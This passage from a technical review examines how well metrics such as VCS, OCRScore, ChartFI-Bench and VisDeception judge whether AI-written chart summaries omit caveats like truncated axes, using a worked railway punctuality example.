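VCS = (1/*N*) × Σ Sim(*I*ᵢ, *I*′ᵢ)

Lim and colleagues add a second measure, OCRScore, for the text on the charts. Text-recognition software extracts the strings from both images, such as titles and axis numbers. With *T*ᵢ for the set of strings on an original and *T*′ᵢ for the set on its redrawn version,

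*P* = Σ |*T*ᵢ ∩ *T*′ᵢ| ÷ Σ |*T*′ᵢ|

*R* = Σ |*T*ᵢ ∩ *T*′ᵢ| ÷ Σ |*T*ᵢ|

OCRScore = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is precision, which falls when the new chart contains text that the original lacks. *R* is recall, which falls when the new chart omits text from the original. The last line combines them into an F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Deleting a sentence from a caption can lower its VCS because the model then has less information for redrawing the chart, whereas it could never lower a ChartVE score. Lim and colleagues tested this sensitivity by correcting errors in a sample of 100 captions by hand. Adding omitted data series raised VCS by 4.7%, compared with 6.1% for correcting invented details about axes and only 1.3% for correcting wrong maxima and minima.

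The instruction not to guess mostly works. Among 100 scripts written from detailed captions, the only fault was one missing axis title, and among 100 written from sparse captions, four contained made-up data. A lucky guess could hide an omission, but guessed data appear to be uncommon.

Some guesses are unavoidable, however, because every value axis needs a range. If the code doesn't set one, Matplotlib sets it automatically.

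### The train chart redrawn

Matplotlib normally starts bars at zero. In the original train chart, the 2016 bar fills one-sixth of the plot's height and the 2024 bar fills five-sixths. If the code draws the same values without setting the axis range, the two bars fill about 91% and 95% of the height. The steep rise across the bars becomes almost level, which makes the unstated truncation easy to see.

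For a line chart, Matplotlib instead fits the axis to the data. Suppose the railway had drawn its figures, which range from 89 to 93, as a line on the same axis from 88 to 94. The default axis would run from about 88.8 to 93.2, so the redrawn line would look at least as steep as the original. Adding the axis's starting point to the caption would barely change the redrawn chart, so the score could miss the same omission.

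The missing years are an even harder case. Summary B states that 2019 to 2021 are missing, so the model might leave a space for them between the bars. That would show the time scale more accurately than the original chart, whose even spacing hides the gap, but it would make the two images less alike. Other researchers redraw misleading charts to remove a distortion before a model reads them, while VCS gives its highest score to a redrawing that keeps the distortion.

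OCRScore can be worked out by hand, unlike VCS, which depends on a trained network. The scores below are calculated from the published formula and are not experimental results. They assume that the original contains 13 strings: a title, a name for the vertical axis, six years, four axis numbers (88, 90, 92 and 94) and the footnote. They also assume that the model draws only bars whose values it can get from the caption, that it adds no title of its own, and that the software reads all the text correctly. An axis that starts at zero is labeled 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. An axis that starts at 88, with no stated upper end, is labeled 88, 90, 92, 94 and 96.

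| Text given to the model | Strings on the new chart | Strings that match the original | OCRScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 7 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Summary A plus the axis caveat | 7 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Summary B, with its other two caveats printed as notes | 9 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Title, axis name and all six values, but no caveats | 13 | 8 | 0.62 |
| The same text plus the axis range | 12 | 12 | 0.96 |

The axis caveat triples Summary A's score because it produces four correct axis numbers. The other two caveats lower the score slightly if the model prints them on the chart, which it may do because it is instructed to include every detail. The original has no note about missing years, and Summary B words the change of definition differently from the footnote, so neither string matches text in the original.

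A plain list of values with no caveats scores higher than Summary B. Adding the axis range raises the list's score to 0.96, even though the list doesn't mention the new definition. Omitting the footnote lowers the score by 0.04, the same amount as omitting the label "2017" would. VCS would probably penalize the missing footnote even less, because the encoder works at a resolution of 512 pixels, where small print may be illegible.

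### Agreement with human judges

To validate both measures, Lim and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of captions from different systems and asked which was better on three criteria. They then counted how often a metric scored the preferred caption higher, which would happen about 50% of the time by guessing.

| Metric | More informative | More accurate | Fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
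| BLEU | 60.5% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| ROUGE | 55.3% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| BERTScore | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| METEOR | 70.3% | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| VCS | 79.3% | 77.0% | 77.3% |

BERTScore and METEOR compare a caption with a reference, as BLEU and ROUGE do, but more flexibly. VCS, which needs no reference, agreed with people eight or nine percentage points more often than METEOR. OCRScore came second, agreeing with people 74.0% of the time on hallucinations. The crowdworkers also agreed well with each other in this study, with a chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) of 0.84 for informativeness and 0.71 for the other two criteria.

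The first criterion makes this study more relevant to omission than a study that only checks for errors. But "informative" meant describing the chart's structure and key insights, the two parts of ChartCap's own schema, and evaluators were asked only which caption had more information. They could therefore prefer a long list of values to Summary B. They were not asked whether a caption would leave its reader with a false belief.

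### Differences that matter and differences that don't

An image encoder has no way of knowing which part of a chart a reader needs. A printed example from VisText shows the problem. A chart of British poultry prices rises to about £4.70 per kilogram in 2013 and then falls to about £4.30 in 2015. Lim and colleagues compare the charts redrawn from three captions:

| Caption by | Description of the trend | Chart type | Image similarity |
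|---|---|---|---|
| A small model trained on ChartCap | Rise, then decline after 2013 | Area chart (correct) | 0.9424 |
| A person | Increase | Area chart (correct) | 0.9395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upward trend | Line graph (wrong) | 0.9199 |

Leaving out the fall in prices lowered the score of the person's caption by 0.003. Claude's caption also left it out but scored a further 0.020 lower, apparently in large part because it named the wrong chart type. The captions differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a shopper would care much more about the recent fall than about whether the area under the line is shaded.

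*ChartEval* (Goswami, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) makes a related complaint that metrics comparing pixels ignore the accuracy of the data. An encoder compares images less literally, but it too may respond to appearance. *Chartographer* (2026) reports cases in which GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered a question correctly from a redrawn chart but not from the original, although the two looked nearly identical to a person. The suggested causes include differences in fonts, colours, line thickness and, perhaps more importantly, image resolution. If VCS is similarly sensitive, naming the colour of the bars could raise a caption's score more than reporting a changed definition.

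Comparing the two charts item by item would show where they differ. *ViCo* (2026), a method for reproducing charts in code, scores four aspects separately, including layout, colour and style. *From Charts to Code* (2025) uses a vision-language model as a judge, which must give a 0 if the new chart has the wrong type or if its trend or scale is fundamentally incorrect. Under that rule, a redrawing of the train chart with bars that start at zero could get a 0 because the caption omitted the axis caveat.

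Any such list needs someone to decide which differences are trivial. *POLYCHARTQA* (2025) prompts a judge to check whether a redrawn chart has the same values, labels, text and main message, and to ignore fonts, gridlines and spacing unless they hinder interpretation. Spacing is a matter of style on most charts, but on the train chart the even spacing conceals the missing years.

### Summaries too short to redraw

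Human-written text from Pew scores lower on both measures than captions from the small model trained on ChartCap. In Lim and colleagues' test on 1,000 Pew charts, the human text had a VCS of 0.69 and an OCRScore of 0.10, while the model's captions had 0.80 and 0.18. The model's captions may well be more complete, but Pew's editors wrote for people who could see the chart, so they didn't have to include everything a program would need to reproduce it.

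Wang and colleagues raise this objection in *ChartFI*. Redrawing requires fine details that real descriptions rarely contain, because their writers usually summarize the main points. ChartCap's captions average 231 words, while Summary B has 55. Wang's team also argues that narrating axis labels repeats what readers can see and makes them switch between text and chart. That argument doesn't apply to blind readers, who can't see the axis, and the team makes an exception for visual details that support a larger point. The axis caveat in Summary B fits that exception because it affects how a reader should interpret the rise in punctuality.

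Giving the model the data table along with the summary would reduce the score's dependence on length, because the model could draw all six bars without needing the summary to list their values. The difference between Summaries A and B would then come from their caveats, with the bars starting at zero for A and at 88 for B. But this would help only with caveats that change the drawing, and the new definition of "on time" doesn't change any of the bars.

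## ChartFI-Bench: adding coverage and insight to faithfulness

A metric that compares statements instead of redrawn charts could detect a missing caveat about a changed definition if someone has first written down what a good description should say. Wang and colleagues did this for 896 charts from research papers. Their benchmark, ChartFI-Bench, appeared in May 2026 and has four metrics. Faithfulness measures whether a description's statements are right, and Coverage measures how far they match a reference description. Informativeness gives more weight to statistics, patterns and context than to axes, and Acuity measures the use of expert knowledge.

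### Where the references come from

The team downloaded all arXiv preprints from January 2024 to February 2026 and kept 54,335 papers that leading conferences or journals had accepted. These papers contained 302,977 figures. Language models, and then three of the researchers, removed diagrams and simple charts, leaving 1,530 charts. A line chart with a single rising trend counted as simple, so the train chart would probably not have made it into the benchmark.

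The final collection is mostly from computer science. Heatmaps make up 30% of it and bar charts only 13%. About two-thirds of the figures combine several charts.

Each reference description went through four steps:

1. The team collected the paragraphs that refer to the figure, and a language model extracted the arguments most relevant to it.
2. GPT-5.2 described the figure from the image alone, covering its construction, statistics and patterns (L1 to L3).
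3. Gemini 3.0 Pro rewrote this draft with the help of the paper's arguments. Its task was to stress the most important findings, explain their causes and cut unfocused lists of details.
4. Three of the researchers checked every claim against the figure and the paper, corrected errors and deleted what they could not verify. Of 992 descriptions, 896 remained.

The manual work on charts and descriptions took about 182 hours. It should have removed most false statements, but the reviewers' two principles, factual fidelity and a coherent narrative, did not require them to look for missing caveats. If a paper explains a change in measurement in a methods paragraph that never refers to the figure, the first step would not collect that explanation. The third step could also cut a caveat as a distraction from the main finding.

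The references average 241 words, which leaves room for caveats. It is unknown how many contain one, because the published breakdown sorts their statements into 13 types, none of which covers missing data, notes or definitions. Adding up its roughly 19,000 entries gives 8% for chart construction, 46% for statistics, 31% for patterns and 14% for knowledge of the field. A statement about a truncated axis would count as chart construction.

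### Four ways to check a statement

Wang and colleagues compared four methods before choosing one for Faithfulness. In two of them, a model judged the text directly against the chart image. In the other two, a model recovered the data from the image, and a program tested the text against that data. They tried each approach on both the original description and a list of separate facts extracted from it. Two of the researchers labelled 938 points in 16 model-written descriptions to serve as the correct answers.

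The simplest method, in which a model compares the original description with the image, did best, with an F1 score of 0.91. This is a rough estimate because the 938 points come from only 16 descriptions, so they are not independent.

The programs often failed because their logic was faulty. For example, one tested for a cluster of points in a region by checking whether the region contained at least one point. Splitting the text into facts could also drop words that carried part of the meaning. In one example, "significantly increase" became "increases", so the checker missed an error about the size of the change.

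The same loss could affect Summary A. Extraction might reduce "It fell in no year shown" to "punctuality never fell", dropping the "shown" that keeps the sentence true. Faithfulness avoids this because its judge reads the original text, but Coverage compares extracted facts, so it could still be affected.

### Faithfulness and the number of facts

The judge is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the score is

Faithfulness = 1 − (wrong facts in the description ÷ facts in the reference)

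The formula divides by the number of facts in the reference, which is unusual. If it divided by the number of facts in the generated description, a writer could reduce an error's effect on the score by adding true statements. Under the formula as printed, adding any true statement leaves the score unchanged.

Summaries A and B therefore both score 1 if the judge reads the train chart and its footnote correctly. If the judge wrongly rejected one of B's caveats and the reference had six facts, B would score 0.83. A caveat can lower the score but never raise it. These scores and those below are calculations, not experimental results.

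### Coverage and the content of the reference

To compute Coverage, a language model turns both descriptions into lists of facts, each with six fields. The first sentence of Summary A might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Trend |
| Parameters | Increase |
| Measure | Trains on time |
| Context | 2016 to 2024 |
| Breakdown | By year |
| Focus | 2016 and 2024 |

A program then gives each pair of facts, one from each list, a similarity between 0 and 1. Parameters and measure count for 0.3 each, context for 0.2, and breakdown and focus for 0.1 each. The program accepts pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7, starting with the highest, and uses each fact only once. With *k* accepted pairs,

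precision = *k* ÷ facts in the generated description

recall = *k* ÷ facts in the reference

F1 combines the two, as in OCRScore.

Wang and colleagues define coverage as recall, then use F1 as the single balanced score, which matters when scoring caveats. The table assumes that each sentence of A and B becomes one fact and that identical sentences match.

| Reference | Generated summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
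|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When B is the reference, Coverage scores A well below B, as a measure of omission should. When A is the reference, both summaries have the same recall, but adding the caveats lowers F1 by a third, just as adding three irrelevant sentences would.

*InsightEval* (2025), a benchmark for programs that look for findings in data tables, partly addresses this. It evaluates findings that match no reference again for novelty, so a useful addition can still earn credit. For the train chart, this would help B if the reference lacked B's caveats, but A would lose no credit for leaving them out.

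Even a reference with caveats may not be enough, because facts can match despite important differences. Suppose the reference says that punctuality rose "under the 10-minute rule" and the program records this condition under context. A generated fact without the condition would lose at most 0.2 in similarity and still match at 0.8. A trend's parameters give only its direction or shape, so "rose slightly" and "rose sharply" may also become the same fact.

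The weights could even let contradictory facts match. If punctuality rises in one fact and falls in another, and all other fields agree, the pair loses 0.3 for the parameters and scores exactly 0.7, which is enough for a match. The full matching rules in the supplement may prevent this. If they don't, Coverage has a weakness that the team criticises in BLEU.

### How seven models scored

Wang and colleagues asked seven models to write a paragraph of at least 150 words about each figure. GPT-5.4 scored highest on Faithfulness, at 0.95, but only 0.34 on Coverage. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 0.73 on Faithfulness. If a reference contains about 21 facts, as the published breakdown suggests, these Faithfulness scores mean about one wrong fact per description for GPT-5.4 and almost six for Llama 4 Scout.

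Models often mixed up which colour stood for which category, and misread the heights of bars without printed values. They also tended to treat whatever stood out visually, such as the darkest cells of a heatmap, as important without checking whether it mattered to the findings. This habit would be particularly harmful on a chart with a truncated axis, because the truncation creates part of what stands out.

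A Coverage score of 0.34 looks like a serious case of omission, but there are several harmless ways to get one:

- The models saw only the figure, while Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the references with arguments from the paper. No amount of care would let a model report an experimental detail that the figure doesn't show.
- A model could follow its instructions with 150 words and would then have to leave out much of a 241-word reference.
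- The same finding can end up under different types in the two lists and fail to match. The team names this as a limitation, although its program converts between some types, such as "highest value" and "ranked first".
- F1 also falls when a model reports something true that the reference leaves out.

Coverage also gives every fact in the reference the same weight. Suppose a reference for the train chart had 21 facts, one of them the new definition of "on time". A summary that matched the other 20 and added nothing else would have a recall of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.98, the same as if it had left out only the value for 2017. A summary can therefore have almost perfect Coverage and still omit the one fact that would have changed a reader's mind, while a summary with low Coverage may not mislead anyone.

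Low Coverage is still a reason to look more closely. A developer could list the unmatched reference facts and pick out those that limit how a chart should be read. The 0.34 alone doesn't show how many such facts there are.

### Agreement with experts

Six experts rated 80 of the models' descriptions on the four dimensions. The rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.69 on every dimension. With 80 descriptions, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.79.

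One expert rated each description. To measure agreement between experts, the team had two pairs each rate six descriptions. The correlations averaged above 0.8, but twelve descriptions are too few to estimate agreement precisely.

The result is evidence that the metrics measure what Wang and colleagues intended. But the experts had studied the same four definitions and discussed example ratings before they began rating, so a correlation with their Coverage ratings can't show whether they would have considered a missing caveat worse than a missing value.

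### References written by the charts' authors

For 43 charts, Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with references written by the charts' own authors. These authors knew the data better than any model and were best placed to know its caveats, but they stressed the advantages of their own methods and gave other data less attention.

This is normal in a research paper, and a reader with the whole figure can also look at the competing methods. The text becomes a problem when it serves as the standard for other summaries, because the person who knows a chart best may also have the strongest reason to describe it selectively. The railway's press office, for example, might well write Summary A as the reference for the train chart, and coverage would then penalize Summary B for its three caveats.

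The benchmark's main references are partly subject to this influence. GPT-5.2 wrote its draft without seeing the paper, which gives some protection, but Gemini 3.0 Pro then revised the draft around arguments from the same authors.

A second description by someone with a different interest would be a better safeguard than either kind of reference alone. A passengers' association, for example, would readily mention that the railway had doubled the permitted delay.

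### Informativeness and the weight of an axis

Informativeness depends on the levels of a description's statements. Wang and colleagues give L1 a base weight of 1, L2 a weight of 6, and L3 and L4 a weight of 7 each. They say that they found these weights by experiment. The reference then adjusts them. With *b* as the base weight of a level and *p* as that level's share of the reference,

adjusted weight = *b* × e^*p*

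The adjusted weights are scaled to sum to 1, and Informativeness is the average weight of the statements in the generated description. A level that makes up more of the reference therefore gets more weight, and a level absent from the reference keeps its base weight before scaling.

Suppose the four levels have equal shares in the reference for the train chart. The scaled weights are then 1/21, 6/21, 7/21 and 7/21. Summary A has two L3 sentences and one L2 sentence. If all three of B's caveats count as L1, the scores are

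A = (7 + 7 + 6) ÷ (3 × 21) = 0.32

B = (7 + 7 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ (6 × 21) = 0.18

The highest possible score is 0.33, so A is close to the maximum, and B scores more than two-fifths lower than A. Using the benchmark's average shares of the four levels instead of equal shares gives similar scores of 0.34 for A and 0.19 for B. A more generous judge might count the changed definition as context and put it in L4, but B would still reach only 0.23.

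No reference could reverse the order as long as the caveats count as L1. A share lies between 0 and 1, so the adjustment can multiply a base weight by at most e (about 2.72). Even if a reference consisted entirely of statements about axes, an L1 sentence would have an adjusted weight of 2.72 and an L2 sentence would have 6, so adding an L1 caveat to A always lowers the average.

B's score would rise to 0.33, slightly above A's, if three sentences of outside context replaced its caveats. These sentences, which count as L4, might say that the pandemic reduced crowding, that new trains broke down less often and that the railway hired more drivers. Informativeness doesn't measure whether such explanations are true. Faithfulness has to penalize any false ones, but its judge can compare them only with the chart.

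Wang and colleagues had sensible reasons to give L1 a low weight. They found that models tend to produce L1 content, which may be accurate but does little to explain a chart's main findings, and they object to repeating axes that readers can see. Qu and Zhang (2026) have a similar goal in *From Data to Insights*. They use a program to calculate statistics such as the minimum and maximum, and they prompt the model not to describe chart elements explicitly. A model that followed this instruction would leave out the axis caveat even if it had detected the truncation.

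That objection holds for a reader who can see the chart and already knows where its axis starts, but not for blind readers or anyone else who gets the summary without the chart, for example in a search result or a message. Wang and colleagues begin their paper by naming accessibility and retrieval among the uses of chart descriptions. Informativeness can't be adjusted for such readers, so it gives the same sentence the same low weight whether or not the axis is visible.

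The objection is also weaker for B's other two caveats. The footnote is on the chart but easy to overlook, and explaining what it means for the rise in punctuality is interpretation. The formula also doesn't make the team's exception for visual details that support a larger point, because it weights a sentence by its level, not by what it contributes. A writer could get around this by merging a caveat with a finding, as in "Because the axis starts at 88%, the small rise looks dramatic". A judge might well place that sentence in L3, which would give it seven times the base weight for much the same information.

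### Acuity and explanations that the chart can't support

Acuity is the average of up to five grades:

Acuity = (*A*₁ + … + *A*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The grades measure how accurate and relevant the domain knowledge is, how efficiently the description uses it, and how well the description selects the most important findings, explains causes, and combines several variables. The last grade applies only if the chart has more than one variable to discuss. Three of the grades for the seven models were as follows.

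| Model | Choice of findings | Explanation of causes | Combination of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.32 | 2.44 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.20 | 2.54 | 3.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.98 | 2.47 | 3.06 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.03 | 2.38 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.76 | 2.38 | 3.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.16 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.99 |

Every model did worst at explaining causes, which a chart alone rarely shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the grades, so it may have favoured Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 also grade the 80 descriptions from the expert study, and the correlations between the two judges' grades were above 0.69. This agreement supports the choice of judge, though GPT-5.4 had written some of those descriptions itself.

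Of the four metrics, Acuity leaves the most room to reward a caveat that the reference lacks. A judge who knows how railways report delays could credit Summary B with the insight that the new definition matters more than the highest bar. To earn the grade for explaining causes, a summary must also clearly separate supported interpretation from speculation. But a judge could give a good grade to a fluent explanation of the rise without checking whether the rise was real.

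Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026) run into this difficulty in *Beyond Description*, which uses a similar evaluation. They collected 240 charts and expert summaries from Our World in Data and had a GPT model grade generated insights from 1 to 5 against the experts' text. In a printed comparison, they mark sentences that "merely state facts" as lacking insight. By that standard, all three caveats in Summary B would lack insight too.

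One summary in that comparison, written by Bai and colleagues' own system, reports that cancer mortality nearly doubled in Australia and Canada, "suggesting rising incidence". The other describes the same chart as showing each cause's share of deaths. If that is right, cancer's share could have nearly doubled because fewer people were dying of heart disease, and the reader most needs the sentence that says what the chart measures.

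## VisDeception, Misviz and related tests: charts designed to mislead

A model must detect a truncated axis before it can warn readers about it. Datasets of ordinary chart summaries show little about whether models detect such defects, because they don't label which charts are misleading. Other researchers test models on charts known to mislead. Some ask questions about the data and measure whether the chart's design changes the model's answers, and others ask the model to name the defect.

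### The same data drawn twice

In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) introduce VisDeception, a benchmark of 800 pairs of charts built from ChartQA data. Each pair contains a faithful chart and a version with a single misleading change, and there are 100 pairs for each of eight types of misleading design. The paper sometimes refers to 1,600 pairs, but that is the number of images.

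Both charts in a pair come with the same multiple-choice question, which has seven ordered options and does not mention deception. For truncated bars, the question asks how much two bars differ in value. A script computes the correct option from the data table, so that option is the same for both charts. In one example, the revenues of two football clubs differ by about 15%, so option 3 is correct.

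Misleading charts need to be paired with faithful versions because models also misread ordinary charts. If a model is tested only on a truncated chart and answers wrongly, the truncation may not have caused the mistake.

### The Deception Score

Mahbub and colleagues measure how much further from the correct option a model's answer is when it sees the misleading chart. For pair *i*, let *G*ᵢ be the number of the correct option, *O*ᵢ the model's answer from the faithful chart and *M*ᵢ its answer from the misleading one. For *N* pairs,

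Deception Score = (1/*N*) × Σ (|*M*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ| − |*O*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ|)

Suppose option 2 correctly describes the difference between the first and last bars of the train chart, and a model picks option 3 when the axis starts at zero and option 5 when it starts at 88%. Its error grows from one step to three, so this pair contributes 2. A pair can contribute from −6 to 6.

A score of zero means that the misleading designs added no error overall, but it doesn't prove that the model corrected for them. Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small model, scored exactly 0 on truncated axes and on dual axes. The significance test has no result for either, presumably because the model gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. A pair also contributes nothing to the score when the distortion moves the model's answer from one step below the correct option to one step above it, since both answers are off by one step.

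### Which designs mislead models most

Ten models answered the questions directly from the images. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Design | What the misleading version does | Average of ten models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | Reverses the direction of the axis | 1.85 | 1.97 | 0.18 |
| Inappropriate encoding | Joins separate categories with a line, or shows continuous data as bars | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
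| Data–visual disproportion | Scales bubbles by radius instead of area | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Truncated axis | Starts the bars above zero, or cuts out part of the axis | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Inappropriate colour coding | Uses map colours that are too similar or in no clear order | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Aspect ratio | Stretches or squeezes the chart | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Dual axis | Gives two lines different scales | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
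| Distorted projection | Tilts a pie or donut chart in 3D | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Inverted axes account for more than half of the added error. Existing metrics are also most useful for this design, because a model that misses the inversion reports a fall where the data rise. A consistency check can catch this false claim if the checker reads the axis correctly. The metrics are less useful for truncated axes. Whoever wrote Summary A read the train chart without error and would have a Deception Score of zero, despite leaving out the axis caveat.

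*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also used 800 pairs and ten models, but tested only whether answers changed between the two charts in each pair. Inverted axes significantly affected all ten models, stretched or squeezed charts affected nine, and truncated axes affected seven. In the 2026 study, stretching or squeezing significantly affected only GPT-4o.

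The studies tested different sets of models, but both included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Truncated axes had a highly significant effect on it in 2025 and no detectable effect in 2026. New charts may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a model's result on a design in one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will handle the same design elsewhere.

A significance test and the Deception Score can also give different results for the same answers. Inappropriate encoding raised GPT-4o's error by half a step per chart, but the test showed no significant change (*p* = 0.47). This can happen if some answers move up the scale and others move down, because the changes roughly cancel in the test even though most of them increase the error.

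### When is a rise "strong"?

For questions about a trend, the answer options define its strength by how much of the vertical axis it covers. A slight increase covers less than 25% of the axis range, a moderate one from 25% to less than 75%, and a strong one 75% or more. The table, which is a calculation rather than an experimental result, applies these definitions to the railway's figures, drawn as a line on three different axes.

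| Vertical axis | Share covered by the rise from 89% to 93% | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 4% | Slight increase |
| 88 to 94 | 67% | Moderate increase |
| 89 to 93 | 100% | Strong increase |

The data are the same in all three rows, so the correct answer depends on the designer's choice of axis. This does little harm within VisDeception, because reversing an axis or stretching a chart need not change the range. The benchmark's truncated charts are all bar charts, and their question is about the values.

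But a truncated line chart and its faithful twin would have different correct answers under this definition, which would defeat the purpose of pairing them. Using the definition to check descriptive words in a summary would raise the same difficulty as CHOCOLATE's magnitude errors, because a truncated axis alone could make "sharply" correct. A better standard for "sharply" would have to come from outside the drawing, for example from how much punctuality usually varies between years.

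### Writing down the chart's structure first

Mahbub and colleagues also tested a way to protect models from being misled. The model first converts the chart into structured text that lists the data values, the chart type, and each axis's range and other properties. It then answers the question using both this text and the image. The study ran all 1,600 images through ten models, using both this method and the direct one, for a total of 32,000 responses.

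| Model | Deception Score, direct answer | Deception Score, structure first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |

Eight of the ten models improved, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B got slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative improvement. Its score fell by 76%, but that was only about 60 steps over 800 pairs because the model had little error to begin with. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B improved by more than three times as many steps.

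On truncated axes, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.38 to 0.22, but Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 0.15 to 0.30. Mahbub and colleagues compared the two Gemini models on 50 misleading charts and found two causes of failure. Sometimes Flash correctly identified the defect in the first step but did not account for it in the second. At other times it misread the chart in the first step. On one chart, for example, it identified the truncated axis but recorded a wrong value for Russia.

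The structured text has an optional field called "visual_warnings", in which models often noted truncated or inverted axes. Mahbub and colleagues say that their prompt contains no explicit hint of deception, although the field's name is itself a mild hint. A warning in this field is close to the caveat that a chart summary needs, but a multiple-choice answer can't include it. The study measures whether the warnings helped the model choose the right option, but not how often they were correct or whether a reader would see them.

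### Answering from a table or a redrawn chart

Older models did much worse. Tonglet and colleagues' study of protections for multimodal models, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, tested 18 models on 143 misleading charts with 17 kinds of misleader. The models answered an average of 25.6% of the questions correctly, the score expected from random guessing. They scored 23.4 points higher on a separate set of 124 charts that were not misleading. All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

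People also do badly on misleading charts, though better than the models. On CALVI, a test designed for human readers and one of the sources of the charts, people in earlier studies correctly answered 80% of questions about sound charts and 39% of those about misleading ones. The models averaged 51% and 24%.

Accuracy on charts with a truncated axis was 23.5%. Only one chart in the set implied data that were missing, the defect closest to the railway's absent years. One of the 18 models answered correctly on that chart (5.6%), but a single chart is too little evidence for any conclusion about missing data in general.

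Tonglet and colleagues then tried six protections on three mid-sized open models. The table covers four of them.

| Protection | Misleading charts | Sound charts |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a table and answer from it without the image | Gains of 15.4 to 19.6 points | Significant losses for two models, up to 8.5 points |
| Redraw the chart from the extracted table and answer from the new image | Smaller gains, significant for two models | No significant loss |
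| Keep the image and add the extracted table | No significant gain | Significant loss for one model |
| Keep the image and name its defect in the prompt | Gains of at most 4.9 points, not significant | No significant change |

Models improved when the misleading image was removed, but not when they were given more information alongside it. Even telling a model what was wrong with the chart barely helped. Mahbub and colleagues had more success when they kept the image and added structured text, perhaps because many of their models were stronger, or because the text combined the values and the axes in one record.

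The table's accuracy depends on the extraction. A model extracted tables from 56 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in one sound and one misleading version. The two tables in each pair should have been identical, but they matched perfectly in only four pairs.

### Removing the distortion and its evidence

If a developer uses one of these protections to summarize charts, a table removes both the distortion and the evidence for a caveat about the axis, as it does with ChaTS-Critic. The train chart would therefore probably get a summary like Summary A.

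However, sighted readers often see the chart next to the summary, and its bars still exaggerate the rise. They need a caveat about the exaggeration, which the protected model can no longer write.

If a developer redraws a chart to remove a distortion before the model sees it, the summary can contain a new error. For example, if the redrawn bars start at zero and the model describes its axis, the summary will state that the axis starts at zero, which is false for the chart the reader sees.

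Keeping the evidence in a separate record avoids this trade-off. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *ChartCynics*, a system in which one model inspects enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes. This model isn't given the question, so it can't look only for evidence that supports a particular answer. It writes a diagnosis, such as "The y-axis starts at 15,000", and an instruction, such as "Read the tick values and ignore the heights". Text recognition separately extracts the numbers, and a final model combines them with the diagnosis and instruction.

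The system answered 74.43% of questions correctly on a benchmark of misleading charts, compared with 45.57% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the gain came from training on worked examples of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also penalized the final model during training for choosing the answer that the distortion suggests. They report that this training did not make the model worse on sound charts.

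A summarization program could copy the diagnosis into its text. For the train chart, this would add the caveat about the axis. The final model is instructed to check time series for reversed order and incomplete final periods, and those instructions could be extended to cover missing years. But models are scored on whether they give the right answer, so a model can use the diagnosis without mentioning it.

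### Naming the defect in real charts

Misviz tests whether a model can identify what makes a chart misleading. Tonglet and colleagues collected 2,604 charts from the web. About 31% are not misleading, and the rest are labelled with up to three of 12 kinds of defect, called misleaders. The charts came from two existing collections of misleading charts and two Reddit forums, one for ugly charts and one for beautiful ones. Crowdworkers with PhDs labelled the forum charts. Their agreement on the defects was only moderate (kappa of 0.53), so some answers counted as model errors are debatable.

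The prompt defines all 12 misleaders. In the table, "caught" means the model called a misleading chart misleading, whatever reason it gave. The share of sound charts flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Misleading charts caught | Sound charts flagged | Misleading charts with exactly the right defects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 90.1% | 31% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 39% | 53.6% |
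| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 59% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.9% | 75% | 4.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-32B detected more misleading charts than any other model tested because it flagged almost every chart as misleading. It rarely identified why a chart was misleading, and it couldn't write a useful caveat without that reason.

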